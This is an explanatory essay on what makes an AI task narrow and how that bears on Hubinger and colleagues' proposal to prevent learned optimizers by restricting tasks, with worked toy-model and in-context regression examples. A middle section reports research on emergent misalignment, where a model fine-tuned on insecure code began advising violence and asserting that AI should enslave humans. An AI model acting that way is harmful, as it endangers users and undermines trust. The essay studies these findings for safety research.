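# What makes an AI task narrow: its inputs, its outputs, its objective or the variety of solutions it requires

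## Four ways a task can be narrow

"Narrow AI" usually refers to systems that work only within a limited area, and "general AI" to systems that can take on many kinds of work. The line between the two is hard to draw, because a task can be limited in one respect and open in another. Translation, for example, is narrow in its outputs but about as broad as a task can be in its inputs. A translation system only has to turn text in one language into text in another, so *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls translation a "bounded, episodic" task. But the text can be about anything, from a divorce settlement to a pump manual, and translating it well may require knowing something about the subject.

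The meaning of "narrow" matters because some proposals for making AI safe depend on it. In 2019, Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, proposed that developers could get the benefits of a general-purpose agent from a large collection of AI services, each performing a bounded task for a user or another system. Speech recognition and internet search are existing examples. One service would develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover nearly any kind of work. The same year, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training AI only on highly restricted tasks might make a trained model less likely to carry out its own search for ways to reach some goal. To act on either idea, developers must be able to tell which tasks are bounded or restricted.

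### Tasks, policies and algorithms

Hubinger and colleagues define a task as the distribution of inputs that developers train a system on, together with the objective they use to score its outputs. An instance is one problem from that distribution. If the task is to alphabetize lists of names, one jumbled list is an instance.

A policy is a rule that links situations to actions, while an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for working out an answer. They are easy to confuse because running an algorithm is one way of following a policy. When the task is to sort names, the policy "move the last name to the front and leave the rest alone" may succeed on one particular list of four names, but it fails on most others. The algorithm "take the names one at a time and insert each in its place among the ones before it" sorts every list correctly.

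Whether a policy is good enough depends on the whole task and on how much error the tester will tolerate. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015), a formal treatment of tests for humans, animals and machines, puts every result on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy is acceptable for a task if its expected result is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses. For example, the divisions 6/3 and 1252/626 both equal 2, so the policy "answer 2" is perfect for a task that contains only these two instances, even though it involves no division. A policy that actually divides becomes worthwhile when the task contains a wide range of divisions.

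The base optimizer is the process that selects a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. It is usually gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps to reduce the error on training examples. A learned optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, is a trained model that itself searches among options, such as possible plans, for those that score well on a criterion represented inside the model.

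Something can produce good results without being an optimizer in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not search for anything. The person who designed the cap did the searching. They worry that a learned optimizer's internal criterion may differ from the objective that the developers used in training. The two can agree on every training example and still differ after training.

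### The four measures

A task's **input domain** is the range of inputs it can involve. Reading postcodes on envelopes has a small input domain because every input is a picture of a few characters.

**Output format** is the form that every answer must take. Hernández-Orallo describes a test in which a dolphin called Talon saw two quantities and got a reward for choosing the smaller. In the version with dots on two boards, each answer is a single bit, left or right, but the number, size and position of the dots can vary almost endlessly.

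Machine-learning researchers often define inputs and outputs separately. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) defines a "domain" as a space of possible inputs 𝒳 and a probability distribution P(X) over it, and a "task" as a space of possible labels 𝒴 and a function f that assigns them. Switching from photographs to pencil drawings therefore changes the domain, even if the labels are still "cat" and "dog". The survey's definition of "task" leaves out the inputs, whereas Hubinger and colleagues include them.

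**Objective** is the criterion for scoring outputs, which may cover only the output itself or also its later effects in the world. A spelling checker has a narrow objective if its developers score it on whether it marks the misspelled words in a text. A music service would have a broader objective if it scored its recommendations by whether the listener still subscribed a year later. Each output would still be a song title, but its score would depend on events in the listener's life over that year.

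**Solution variety** is how much the solutions required by a task's instances differ. This measure needs splitting in two, because the instances can require many different answers but only one method. For example, a list of twenty different names can arrive in 20! orders (about 2.4 billion billion), and each order requires its own rearrangement, but insertion sort handles all of them.

The *policy count* is the number of instances, or groups of instances, that each need a distinct policy. The *algorithm count* is the number of distinct general procedures needed to solve all the instances acceptably. Sorting has a very large policy count, if a policy means a fixed list of moves, but an algorithm count of one. Both counts are high for a repairer who handles everything from dripping taps to torn coats, because very little of what fixes a tap helps with a coat.

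Both counts are less firm than they sound. The policy count is the quantity N in a model by which Hubinger and colleagues relate the diversity of a task to the appeal of learned optimizers. They concede that their definition is "somewhat vague", because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. A policy count therefore means little unless the level is stated. In sorting, for example, counting one policy for each starting order gives 2.4 billion billion, while counting the insertion procedure as a single rule from situation to action, which strictly speaking it is, gives one.

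The number of algorithms that count as solving a task depends on how much error the tester tolerates. Hernández-Orallo wrote a program for the dot test that does no counting. It picks 100 random points on each board, checks what share of them land on black, and chooses the board that seems less dark. It scores 0.8675 with 100 points per board, 0.746 with ten, and 0.575 with one, which is still better than guessing. Many animal studies treat 80% as success, and by that standard the 100-point program has solved the task. A stricter tester would have to reject it, since a few large dots can make a board darker than many small ones.

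This matters more when a task mixes several kinds of problem, because a lenient threshold lets a system pass by doing well on the easy kind and badly on the rest. Hernández-Orallo describes an even mixture of two parts where a simple policy scores 0.8 on one and 0.4 on the other. The average of 0.6 may be acceptable even though the harder part is more or less unsolved. With zero tolerance, the policy has to deal with both parts.

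Hernández-Orallo also proposes a test for whether two tasks share a solution. A coin toss before each trial decides which task to present, and the test measures how much effort it takes to find an acceptable policy for the mixture. If that takes no more effort than the first task alone, the first task "covers" the second. For example, a method that can add any other pair of numbers can also do the trivial sums 0 + x, so the other sums cover them. Comparing solutions directly is an advantage because tasks with very similar descriptions can need very different policies, and tasks with very different descriptions can share one. However, Hernández-Orallo does not define the breadth of a task, and leaves open that it may not be "a meaningful notion".

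### Are language models narrow?

Much of the dispute over whether large language models count as narrow AI comes from people measuring narrowness differently. A definition on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the rationalist forum LessWrong, classes them as fairly general because their input domain is broad ("the domain of text is large"). *Keep the Future Human (2023)*, an essay against building general AI, notes that some people call them narrow because their training has only one objective, to predict words. Both observations are correct and compatible with each other.

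Other classifications are harder to place among these four. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise (2026)* classifies every existing system, from Go programs to large language models, as narrow because people designed each for a specific task area. The label then depends on how large an area can be and still count as specific, and language is a very large one. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation (2025)* reports that some policy definitions instead classify systems by output, separating those that produce content from those that produce predictions.

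Replacing the two categories with a scale helps only partly. *Defining AI Agents (2026)* compares a scheme by Morris and colleagues, which has two levels, "narrow" and "general", with one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which has five. The second of those five is mastery of closely related tasks, such as board games, "that share a common structure and type of objective". This level combines two separate measures, since tasks could share a type of objective without sharing a structure.

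Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, grants that a single large model can write poetry, summarize law and debug programs, but still calls the result "broader narrow intelligence", partly because the model cannot change its own structure to suit a problem. Here "narrow" describes the model rather than a task.

### Narrow tasks, narrow data and narrow models

A task is narrow or broad on the four measures above. A set of training data is narrow if its examples cover a small range, and a trained model is narrow if it can do little outside one kind of work. These do not always go together. A developer with a narrow task can sometimes collect data for that task alone and end up with a model that does nothing else. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) points out, for example, that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection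 of text. But the paper's experiments also show how training only on data for a narrow task can fail.

Michaud and colleagues trained small neural networks on strings of 64 bits, together with four switches, each assigned to its own group of four bits. When only one switch is on, the right answer is the parity of its group, that is, whether the number of ones is odd or even. When all four are on, the right answer is the parity of all sixteen bits. Of 40 networks trained only on the sixteen-bit problem, none learned it within two billion samples. When the training data also included the four smaller problems, 27 out of 40 learned it, typically within 200 million samples. This is probably because a network can compute the four small parities in its first layer and combine them in the next, instead of handling all sixteen bits at once. So the training data had to be broader than the narrow task.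 Michaud and colleagues call their setup "fairly contrived" and do not know how strong the effect is on real tasks.

Another way to make a narrow model is to start with a general one and remove what the task does not need. Michaud and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, with Python documents as the narrow task. Cutting the model down and retraining it took less data than training a small model from scratch. However, after retraining, it made little difference whether they had removed the parts that seemed least relevant to Python or parts chosen at random. Their method did not find a separable "Python" section in the model. They tested the trimmed models only on Python, so it is unclear whether these were narrow models or just smaller ones.

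General models also often outperform specialist models at specialist work. *Science Edge Evaluation (2026)* reports that 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3% accuracy on a test of scientific reasoning from experimental evidence, while four science-specialized models averaged 25.0%. The models differ so much that these averages reveal little about the cause. *Intern-S1-Pro (2026)* offers a closer comparison between a large general model and a biology specialist trained on the same underlying biological data. The general model scored 78.14 to the specialist's 2.57 on predicting protein fluorescence, and 72.70 to 19.79 on a protein function task. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth either, because the general model was larger and its developers had rewritten the data in more fluent prose. But it does show that two models trained on the same underlying narrow data can perform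 very differently.

Training on narrow data can also change a model's behavior far outside the task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give violent advice and assert that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The effect did not appear when the training prompts asked for the same insecure code, for example for teaching purposes, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change.

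The data can be narrower still. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that became misaligned after training on number sequences that a misaligned model had generated, even though the researchers had filtered out 666, 911 and other numbers with bad associations.

One explanation is that the source of the broad misalignment was already in the model before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* reports tests on a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had a pattern of internal activity linked to misaligned behaviour before any fine-tuning on bad examples. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised the rate to as high as 45.4%. On this account, the narrow data strengthened something that broad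 training had already put there, so the result would be hard to predict from the fine-tuning data alone. We don't yet know whether this account holds for other models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike (2026)* notes that the competing explanations each rest on a different mix of data, models and training setups, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

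## The proposal to prevent learned optimizers by restricting tasks

Hubinger and colleagues suggested restricting training tasks because they expected varied tasks to favor learned optimizers. A learned optimizer may optimize for something other than the developers' objective, so preventing training from producing one could be safer. The argument is theoretical. They expected learned optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and they saw no good way to check whether a given network was an optimizer without a precise definition of the term.

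Search helps more on some tasks than on others. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a trained model that searches through possible moves has no advantage over one that follows those rules. By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues think survival on the savanna favored a species that could work out what to do.

### Optimization power in bits

Optimization power measures how far a process narrows down a set of options, and each halving of the set counts as one bit. Suppose a maze has 1,024 possible routes and 16 of them reach the exit. Halving 1,024 six times leaves 16, so finding a route that works takes six bits. Picking the single best route takes ten bits.

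The measure comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Yudkowsky counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second-best of eight outcomes measures two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. A one-in-a-million result measures 19.9 bits.

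These figures depend on what would have happened without any optimization. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the meaning of "a million random tries" is unclear. In a maze, for example, someone who turns at random at each junction will find short routes more often than someone who picks at random from a complete list of routes. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems.

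Hubinger and colleagues assume that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. These can come from training, which tunes the parameters, or from the trained model, which can search when it is given a problem. Yudkowsky draws a similar contrast between the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, who did their work once, and the program, which had to search afresh in every game.

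Developers only have to train a model once, and in 2019 they typically used far more computation to train it than to run it, which favored well-tuned rules of thumb. But a search at run time has the advantage of only having to solve the instance at hand, while those rules have to work on every instance of the task.

### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues turn this trade-off into a formula with four quantities:

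- P is the optimization power of the training process, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization power that the trained model itself applies to each instance at run time.
- f(x) is the part of P that training must spend to build a model capable of x bits of search.
- N is the policy count, the number of instances that each need a completely distinct policy.

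After paying for the search ability, training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning. Since no policy helps with more than one instance, it has to divide these bits among all N instances, and each gets (P − f(x))/N. The search ability does not have to be divided, because the trained model can direct all of it at whichever instance it faces. The total for each instance is therefore

(P − f(x))/N + x.

The toy model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total as large as possible, with f(x) no greater than P.

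Adding one more bit of search gives every instance one bit, but it uses about f′(x) bits of the training budget, where f′(x) is the rate at which f rises. Every instance therefore loses about f′(x)/N bits of tuning. The extra search is worth adding as long as f′(x) is less than N, so the best x is the point where f′(x) reaches N or the budget runs out, whichever comes first.

If P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², each extra bit of search uses more of the budget than the one before. Then f′(x) = 2x, and the best x is N/2. But x cannot exceed 100, because 100² uses the whole budget.

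| N | Search, x | Cost of search, f(x) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, search supplies about 0.5% of the total, so a model without it would do almost as well. With 1,000 instances, search supplies all of the total, and a model without search would have only a tenth as many bits. The two sources contribute equally at about 115 instances.

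Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in evolution, which they compare to training. Evolution had to spread its tuning over a huge range of situations, so the behavior it built directly into plants is simple. Animals with nervous systems can behave in more complex ways because they do some of the optimization themselves, using information from their surroundings.

Longer training does not remove the incentive to search. With N = 1,000 and a hundred times the budget, the best x rises from 100 to 500, and tuning adds another 750 bits. Search now supplies five times as much as before, though a smaller share of the total.

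Limiting what the trained model can do at run time is more effective. Hubinger and colleagues note that x already has a ceiling, because a model has limited computation for each problem. If developers lowered that ceiling to 20 bits in the original example with N = 1,000, training would use 400 bits on search and the rest on tuning. Each instance would get 29.6 bits instead of 100, so the restriction would make the system much worse at its task.

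### What N counts

N counts policies, and it can be small even when the inputs vary widely. A task might consist of a million pictures of the same maze, each with different wall colors. One list of turns solves them all, so N is 1. Ten mazes with different layouts give an N of 10, even if the pictures all look alike. Both tasks have the same output format, a list of turns, and the same objective, reaching the exit. Asking for the directions in full sentences would not change N.

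A service can therefore be narrow in Drexler's sense and still have a very large N. A navigation app takes two addresses, returns a route and then stops, and its developers might score it only on travel time. But a city with 100,000 addresses has about ten billion pairs of start and destination, and a great many of them need their own route. Restricting a system to such bounded services therefore does little to reduce N in the toy model.

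In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues show why N is vague by comparing two environments. One always has the same large-scale features but random details. The other has two distinct categories of instance, with little variation within each. They say it is unclear which has the larger N.

The choice of level can reverse the toy model's prediction even when the mazes, scoring and training stay the same. Suppose a task has ten floor plans, and each comes in 100 versions with crates in different places along the corridors. Counting floor plans gives N = 10. With the other assumptions unchanged, the toy model then predicts x = 5 and 997.5 bits of tuning, so the trained model would hardly search at all. Counting individual mazes gives N = 1,000, and the toy model predicts x = 100 with no tuning.

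Neither count quite fits the definition. Counting floor plans is reasonable if a policy can include a rule such as "step around any crate". If a policy is a fixed list of steps, it is reasonable to count mazes instead, but then the policies for two versions of the same floor plan share most of their steps, so they are not completely distinct.

Hubinger and colleagues respond by holding diversity constant at every level except one and asking what happens when that one changes. If the number of floor plans doubles to 20 and each still has 100 versions, N doubles whether it counts floor plans or versions. The best x rises from 5 to 10 if N counts floor plans, and stays at its maximum of 100 if N counts versions. So the toy model can show that adding floor plans will not reduce the incentive to search, but a developer cannot use it to work out how many floor plans are safe.

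### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats f(x) as independent of N, so building a given amount of search ability takes the same effort however varied the task is. Hubinger and colleagues justify this on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment. They accept that this is not completely true, but think the toy model should hold if environments differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard that optimization is.

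This is plausible for mazes. A program searching for a route has to list the possible moves, work out where each leads and check whether it has reached the exit, and the same program can do that in any maze. It is less plausible for the repairer of taps and coats, who would have to predict the effects of quite different actions in each case.

In the extreme case, every instance would need its own search ability, so the cost in the example would be N × x² instead of x². The total for each instance would be P/N − x² + x, which is largest at x = ½ for any N, so more variety would give no extra reason to search. In an intermediate case, where the cost grows with the square root of N, the best x is 5 at N = 100 and about 16 at N = 1,000, compared with 50 and 100 in the original example.

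The argument therefore depends on both kinds of solution variety. It is strongest when the policy count is high and the algorithm count is low, that is, when the instances need many different answers but one search procedure can find them all. If the algorithm count rises too, the advantage of search shrinks.

The other main assumption is that the policies have nothing in common, but in practice learning to recognize a wall helps in every maze. A small overlap between the policies is enough to remove most of the effect. Suppose that a tenth of the tuning helps with all instances, so training has to divide only the other nine tenths. With N = 1,000, the best x falls from 100 to about 5. It never rises above 5, however large N becomes, because a larger x would mean giving up too much of the shared tuning.

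The toy model also assumes that training will find the best x. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that it may miss a good algorithm if similar algorithms all perform badly. A search procedure, for example, may be useless until most of its parts are in place, so training would give little reward for building the first few. They acknowledge that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and it is best read as a reason to expect varied tasks to favor search somewhat.

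### A single maze can be enough

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument does not depend on the task requiring varied solutions. Training tends to favor simple models, and when a policy is long, a model that stores a search procedure for finding the correct actions can be simpler than one that stores every action.

Their example is a task with only one maze, which the trained model receives as its input. If the maze is long and complicated, listing every turn takes a lot of space, while a general program for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. A training process that strongly prefers short programs might therefore produce a model that can solve all mazes, even though it has seen only one.

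Whether a list of turns or a path-finding program is shorter depends on how many junctions the route passes. For example, if it passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each, the list takes 10,000 bits, while a simple path-finding program might fit in 250 bytes, or 2,000 bits. If the route passes only 20 such junctions, the list takes 20 bits.

The two arguments lead to different predictions for the long maze. Its policy count is 1, and the toy model with the earlier numbers gives x = ½, which is almost no search. Under the compression argument, search is likely if the preference for short programs is strong enough. The predictions also differ for tasks whose instances have a lot in common. Overlapping policies weaken the case for search in the toy model, but Hubinger and colleagues expect compression to matter most when the details vary and the overall structure stays the same. They give Go,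 chess and shogi as examples because one strategy of guided search works across an enormous number of positions. By contrast, a classifier trained on random noise has no structure to exploit, so it can only memorize the answers.

This is a serious problem for the proposal to restrict tasks, at least if restricting a task means reducing the number or variety of its instances. A developer could cut a task down to one maze and still get a general maze-solver. To avoid that, the developer would have to choose tasks whose policies can be written down briefly without using search, as in tic-tac-toe or the maze with 20 junctions. Neither the number of policies nor the range of inputs measures whether a task meets this condition.

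The severity of the problem depends on how strongly real training favors short descriptions, and on whether search counts as short in a neural network. The length of a computer program is only a rough guide. A network with billions of parameters has plenty of room to memorize 10,000 turns. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Hubinger guessed that it is not very hard to write a search procedure in a network's parameters, but admitted not knowing how simple such a procedure is in the sense of simplicity that matters in training. Hubinger also expected longer training to make learned optimizers more likely, because training that continues after the model fits its data has time to move from the first solution found to a simpler one.

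A preference for speed would instead work against search. Hubinger compared a search procedure with a lookup table that lists the right action for every situation. The table takes up far more space but gives an answer quickly, while a search has to generate options and compare them. Developers could therefore discourage search by penalizing long computations or by using networks with few layers, which leave little room for working through options in sequence. Hubinger doubted that the field would go this way. Simple functions tend to work on new data, whereas a table is of little help in situations it doesn't list.

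Developers could also write the search by hand and have the network learn only what to search for. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this would reduce the benefit of a learned optimizer, since the system would already have much of the optimization it needs. The toy model cannot represent this reduction because its formula gives an extra bit the same value however many the system already has. Adding hand-written search therefore leaves the best x unchanged.

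### Learned optimizers inside a system of services

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building many separate services might keep tasks restricted "while still remaining competitive with other approaches". The toy model is one way to check whether the services would be competitive.

Suppose developers replace one system that handles 1,000 instances with 100 services that handle ten each. If the services share the original budget of 10,000 bits, each gets 100, spends 25 of them on search and ends up with 12.5 bits per instance, compared with 100 for the single system. If each service gets its own 10,000 bits, the result is 1,002.5 bits per instance, compared with 1,250 for a single system with the same combined budget of a million bits. The services keep x down to 5, as intended, but they perform worse at both budgets because each has to spend bits on its own search ability, while the single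 system develops that ability once and uses it on every instance.

This disadvantage depends on the assumption that the resources needed for search don't vary with N. If every instance needed its own search ability, the services and the single system would tie at 1,000.25 bits with the larger budget. But then variety would not favor search either, and there would be no reason to split the system up. In this example, restricting tasks is therefore useful only under the same assumption that puts the services at a disadvantage.

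*Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization*, part of a project that maps disagreements about the risks of advanced AI, gives a counterargument. If future systems can learn from few examples, developers may be able to build a capable AI from many highly specialized algorithms, and learned optimizers would have less of an advantage. The paper also treats whether the training task is "generic" as a crux. Predicting the next word in a large collection of text is generic because the text can contain material relevant to almost any specialized task. Solving math word problems is more specific. Next-word prediction has a single objective and a simple output, so restricting only objectives and outputs would not exclude it.

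Even if developers divide the work into services, learned optimizers could still arise. In Drexler's scheme, some services develop other services, in a chain that ends with one that does a particular job for a user. Hubinger and colleagues note that this final service could be a learned optimizer, with the service that trained it as its base optimizer. A service in the middle of the chain could be one too. The service above trains it to optimize the service below, and it may learn a criterion that differs from the one it was trained on.

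Intermediate services, which develop other systems, are harder to restrict than the services that perform the final tasks. A service that only plans bus timetables has a limited range of problems, but one that develops timetable planners, speech recognizers and protein models has to produce something different each time. Splitting up the final tasks moves much of the variety to the services that develop systems for those tasks.

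Another option is to restrict the subject matter. On AXRP, Hubinger described a proposal called STEM AI, which would confine AI to scientific and mathematical problems such as chemistry and protein folding. The aim is to keep models from learning about humans and other optimizers, since modeling them might itself encourage search. This would not necessarily make N small, because protein folding alone covers a great many proteins. Hubinger thought such systems could accomplish a lot, but acknowledged that they would be hard to use for running a company or doing AI research.

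Hubinger has since been less hopeful about avoiding learned optimizers. When a reader asked whether preventing them would drastically reduce what a system could do, Hubinger replied that the question was still open, but that learned optimizers were "likely inevitable" in any safe general AI able to compete with systems built without regard for safety. Hubinger preferred to accept that training will produce a learned optimizer and to have a very strong case for why its objective will be the right one.

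## Regression: one format, many functions to fit

Regression means predicting a number from other numbers, such as a flat's rent from its floor area, its age and its distance from the city center. The name covers two tasks that both output a single number, and developers score both by the squared difference between the predicted and the actual value. But one task requires a far wider variety of solutions than the other.

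The first task has one function to learn. Developers train a model on the rents of flats in one city, and the model then applies the same function to every flat. This task is narrow on all four measures: the input is three numbers, the output is one number, the objective scores only the output, and one function works for every flat.

In the second task, each input contains a small dataset and a question about it. The model might receive the pairs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7), followed by x = 4. The answer is 9, because the pairs lie on the line y = 2x + 1. The next input might contain (1, 10), (2, 8) and (3, 6), again followed by x = 4, but the answer is now 4. The model's parameters do not change between the two inputs, so it has to infer each function from the examples. Solving a new problem this way is called in-context learning.

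If an instance is one dataset and a policy is a fixed function from x to y, the second task has an unlimited policy count, since there are infinitely many lines. Yet one algorithm, least squares, solves every instance by picking the line with the smallest total squared error on the examples. For a line through the origin, the slope is Σxy/Σx². When the examples are noisy, ridge regression often does better. It adds a penalty for large coefficients, which changes the slope to Σxy/(Σx² + λ) and limits how far a few unlucky examples can pull the estimate.

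The second task therefore has a high policy count and a low algorithm count, the combination that most favors learned optimizers in the toy model. It is also easy to experiment on, because a researcher can change the number of functions used in training without changing anything else.

### Varying the number of functions

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran this experiment on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each function was defined by eight random coefficients. To produce an example, they drew eight random numbers, x, multiplied each by its coefficient, and summed the results with some noise to get y. Each training sequence held 16 examples from one function, and the transformer predicted each y from its x and the pairs before it.

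Raventós and colleagues drew M functions before training and used only those. Their main model had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences, whatever the value of M. The points and noise were new in each sequence, so only the functions repeated. They call each function a "task", but in Hubinger and colleagues' sense all the functions belong to one task, because they share a single distribution and objective.

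They compared the transformer with two reference predictors. The first, the memorizing predictor, takes a weighted average of only the M training functions, where each function's weight falls exponentially with its squared error on the examples. No predictor has a lower average error on the training functions. The second is ridge regression with λ equal to the noise variance, which is the best possible predictor for functions newly drawn from the full range.

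Suppose there are only two training functions, y = x and y = 3x, and the examples come from a new function, y = 2.5x. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment. After one example, (1, 2.5), the memorizing predictor gives y = 3x about 98% of the weight and estimates a slope of 2.96. Ridge regression estimates 2.0, because the penalty pulls its estimate toward zero. After ten such examples, ridge regression estimates 2.44, while the memorizing predictor estimates 3, and more examples won't change that.

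With up to about 2⁶ (64) training functions, the transformer closely matched the memorizing predictor, doing well on the training functions and badly on new ones. As the number of training functions increased, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression, and it did much better than the memorizing predictor on new functions. Raventós and colleagues also tested functions partway between two training functions. With 2¹⁰ (1,024) training functions, the transformer did better than the memorizing predictor on these but worse than ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ (32,768), it did as well as ridge regression.

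They located the threshold by giving the transformer more sequences from the same functions. Up to somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions, the extra data made the transformer more like the memorizing predictor, which is the best solution for the training data. Above that, it made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a better training score. A smaller model with four layers had a lower threshold of about 2^11.5, or 2,900 functions, and training it four times as long did not change this.

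The transformer also beat a blurred version of the memorizing predictor, which Raventós and colleagues built to check whether the transformer was still memorizing, only imprecisely. They replaced each stored function with a cloud of similar ones and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new functions.

The threshold also depended on the network. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters during training, lowered it but also made the models perform worse. Adding layers to the small model raised it, as expected if a bigger network can store more functions before a general method becomes easier. By the usual count for this architecture, the main model has about 1.6 million parameters in its layers and the small one about 200,000. In both models, the total number of coefficients in all the functions at the threshold is between 8% and 17% of the number of parameters. This match may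 be a coincidence, because widening the main model did not raise its threshold.

### Theories of the threshold

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) explain the transition using a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model has a single layer of linear attention. Attention lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input, and the linear version leaves out the usual normalization. In their analysis, the number of coefficients in each function, d, grows without limit. The number of examples per input and the number of training functions, k, grow in proportion to d, and the number of training sequences grows in proportion to d².

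They measure reliance on memory by subtracting the model's error on training functions from its error on new ones. Ridge regression has a gap of zero because it treats both alike. With long inputs, plenty of training data and negligible noise, the gap for linear attention is

1 − k/d if k is less than d, and 0 if k is greater than d.

A gap of 1 equals the average squared error of a model that always answers zero. With d = 100, the formula gives a gap of 0.5 for 50 training functions, 0.1 for 90, and none for 101. Fifty functions can vary in only 50 independent directions, so training gives no information about the other 50. Once k reaches d, the training functions cover every direction, and any new function is a combination of them. The memorizing predictor gains much less from this coverage, because it needs a stored function close to each new one, and the number of stored functions required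 grows exponentially with d.

This theory explains how the threshold grows better than it explains its size. Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ for functions with 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, which is also proportional to d. But Lu and colleagues put the transition at one function per coefficient, so eight coefficients require only eight functions, about 2,000 times fewer than the main model needed. Part of the difference is that one threshold concerns the size of an error and the other the effect of more data. Another likely reason is that a single layer of linear attention has little room to memorize individual functions. Lu and colleagues also trained small nonlinear transformers, in which the gap approached zero even before k reached d.

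Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat training as a competition between the memorizing predictor and the general one. After t training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC,

where ΔL is how much better memorizing fits the training data, ΔC is how much more complex it is, and γ and α are constants. Early in training the first term is small, so the simpler, general method has the advantage. The first term then grows with t. Adding functions makes the memorizing predictor more complex, since it has more to store, and so delays the point at which it takes over. With three constants fitted to a few training runs, the formula predicted the outputs of transformers on linear regression with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

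This account conflicts with that of Raventós and colleagues on what happens above the threshold. If memorizing fits the training data even slightly better, the first term must eventually dominate, so the general method would be temporary, however long it lasted. Wurgaft and colleagues did observe a slow drift toward memorizing when there were many functions, but in a simpler task, estimating the mix of balls in an urn.

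Both outcomes may be possible. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers to predict random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one, and found evidence of two thresholds in the number of training processes. Below the lower threshold, the network memorized the processes. Between the two, it first learned a general method and later replaced it with memorization. Above the upper threshold, the general method seemed to last indefinitely, apparently because the network could no longer store and retrieve so many processes reliably. If regression works the same way, the general method is permanent only when there are more functions than the network can memorize.

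A large number of training functions also does not guarantee a method that works everywhere if the functions are all alike. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each linear function as a point on a sphere and trains transformers on functions from a cap around one pole. Even a tiny cap contains infinitely many functions, but the paper reports that models could handle functions from the opposite side only if the cap extended to about 120 degrees from the pole (180 degrees covers the whole sphere).

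### Gradient descent inside a transformer

These experiments show what the transformer predicts but not how it arrives at the prediction. One proposal is that it runs gradient descent on the examples in its input. Unlike the gradient descent used in training, this would not change the transformer's parameters. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one layer of linear attention can do the same calculation as one step of gradient descent.

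Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on y = 2x, and the question is x = 3. The right answer is 6. Gradient descent starts with a slope w of 0 and changes it by

Δw = (η/n) × Σ(y − wx)x,

where n is the number of examples and η sets the size of the step. With n = 2 and η = 0.2, the change is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The slope is now 1, so the prediction at x = 3 is 3.

The attention layer reaches the same prediction without computing the slope explicitly. It multiplies the x in the question by the x in each example, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies these by each example's y, which gives 6 and 24, and scales their sum by 0.1 to get 3. The layer also subtracts the new slope's prediction from each example's y, leaving 1 and 2. The next layer does the same with these remainders and adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5 to the prediction.

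| Layers | Equivalent slope | Remainders of y | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

The error halves with each layer. The least-squares formula, by contrast, gives the exact slope immediately: Σxy/Σx² = 10/5 = 2.

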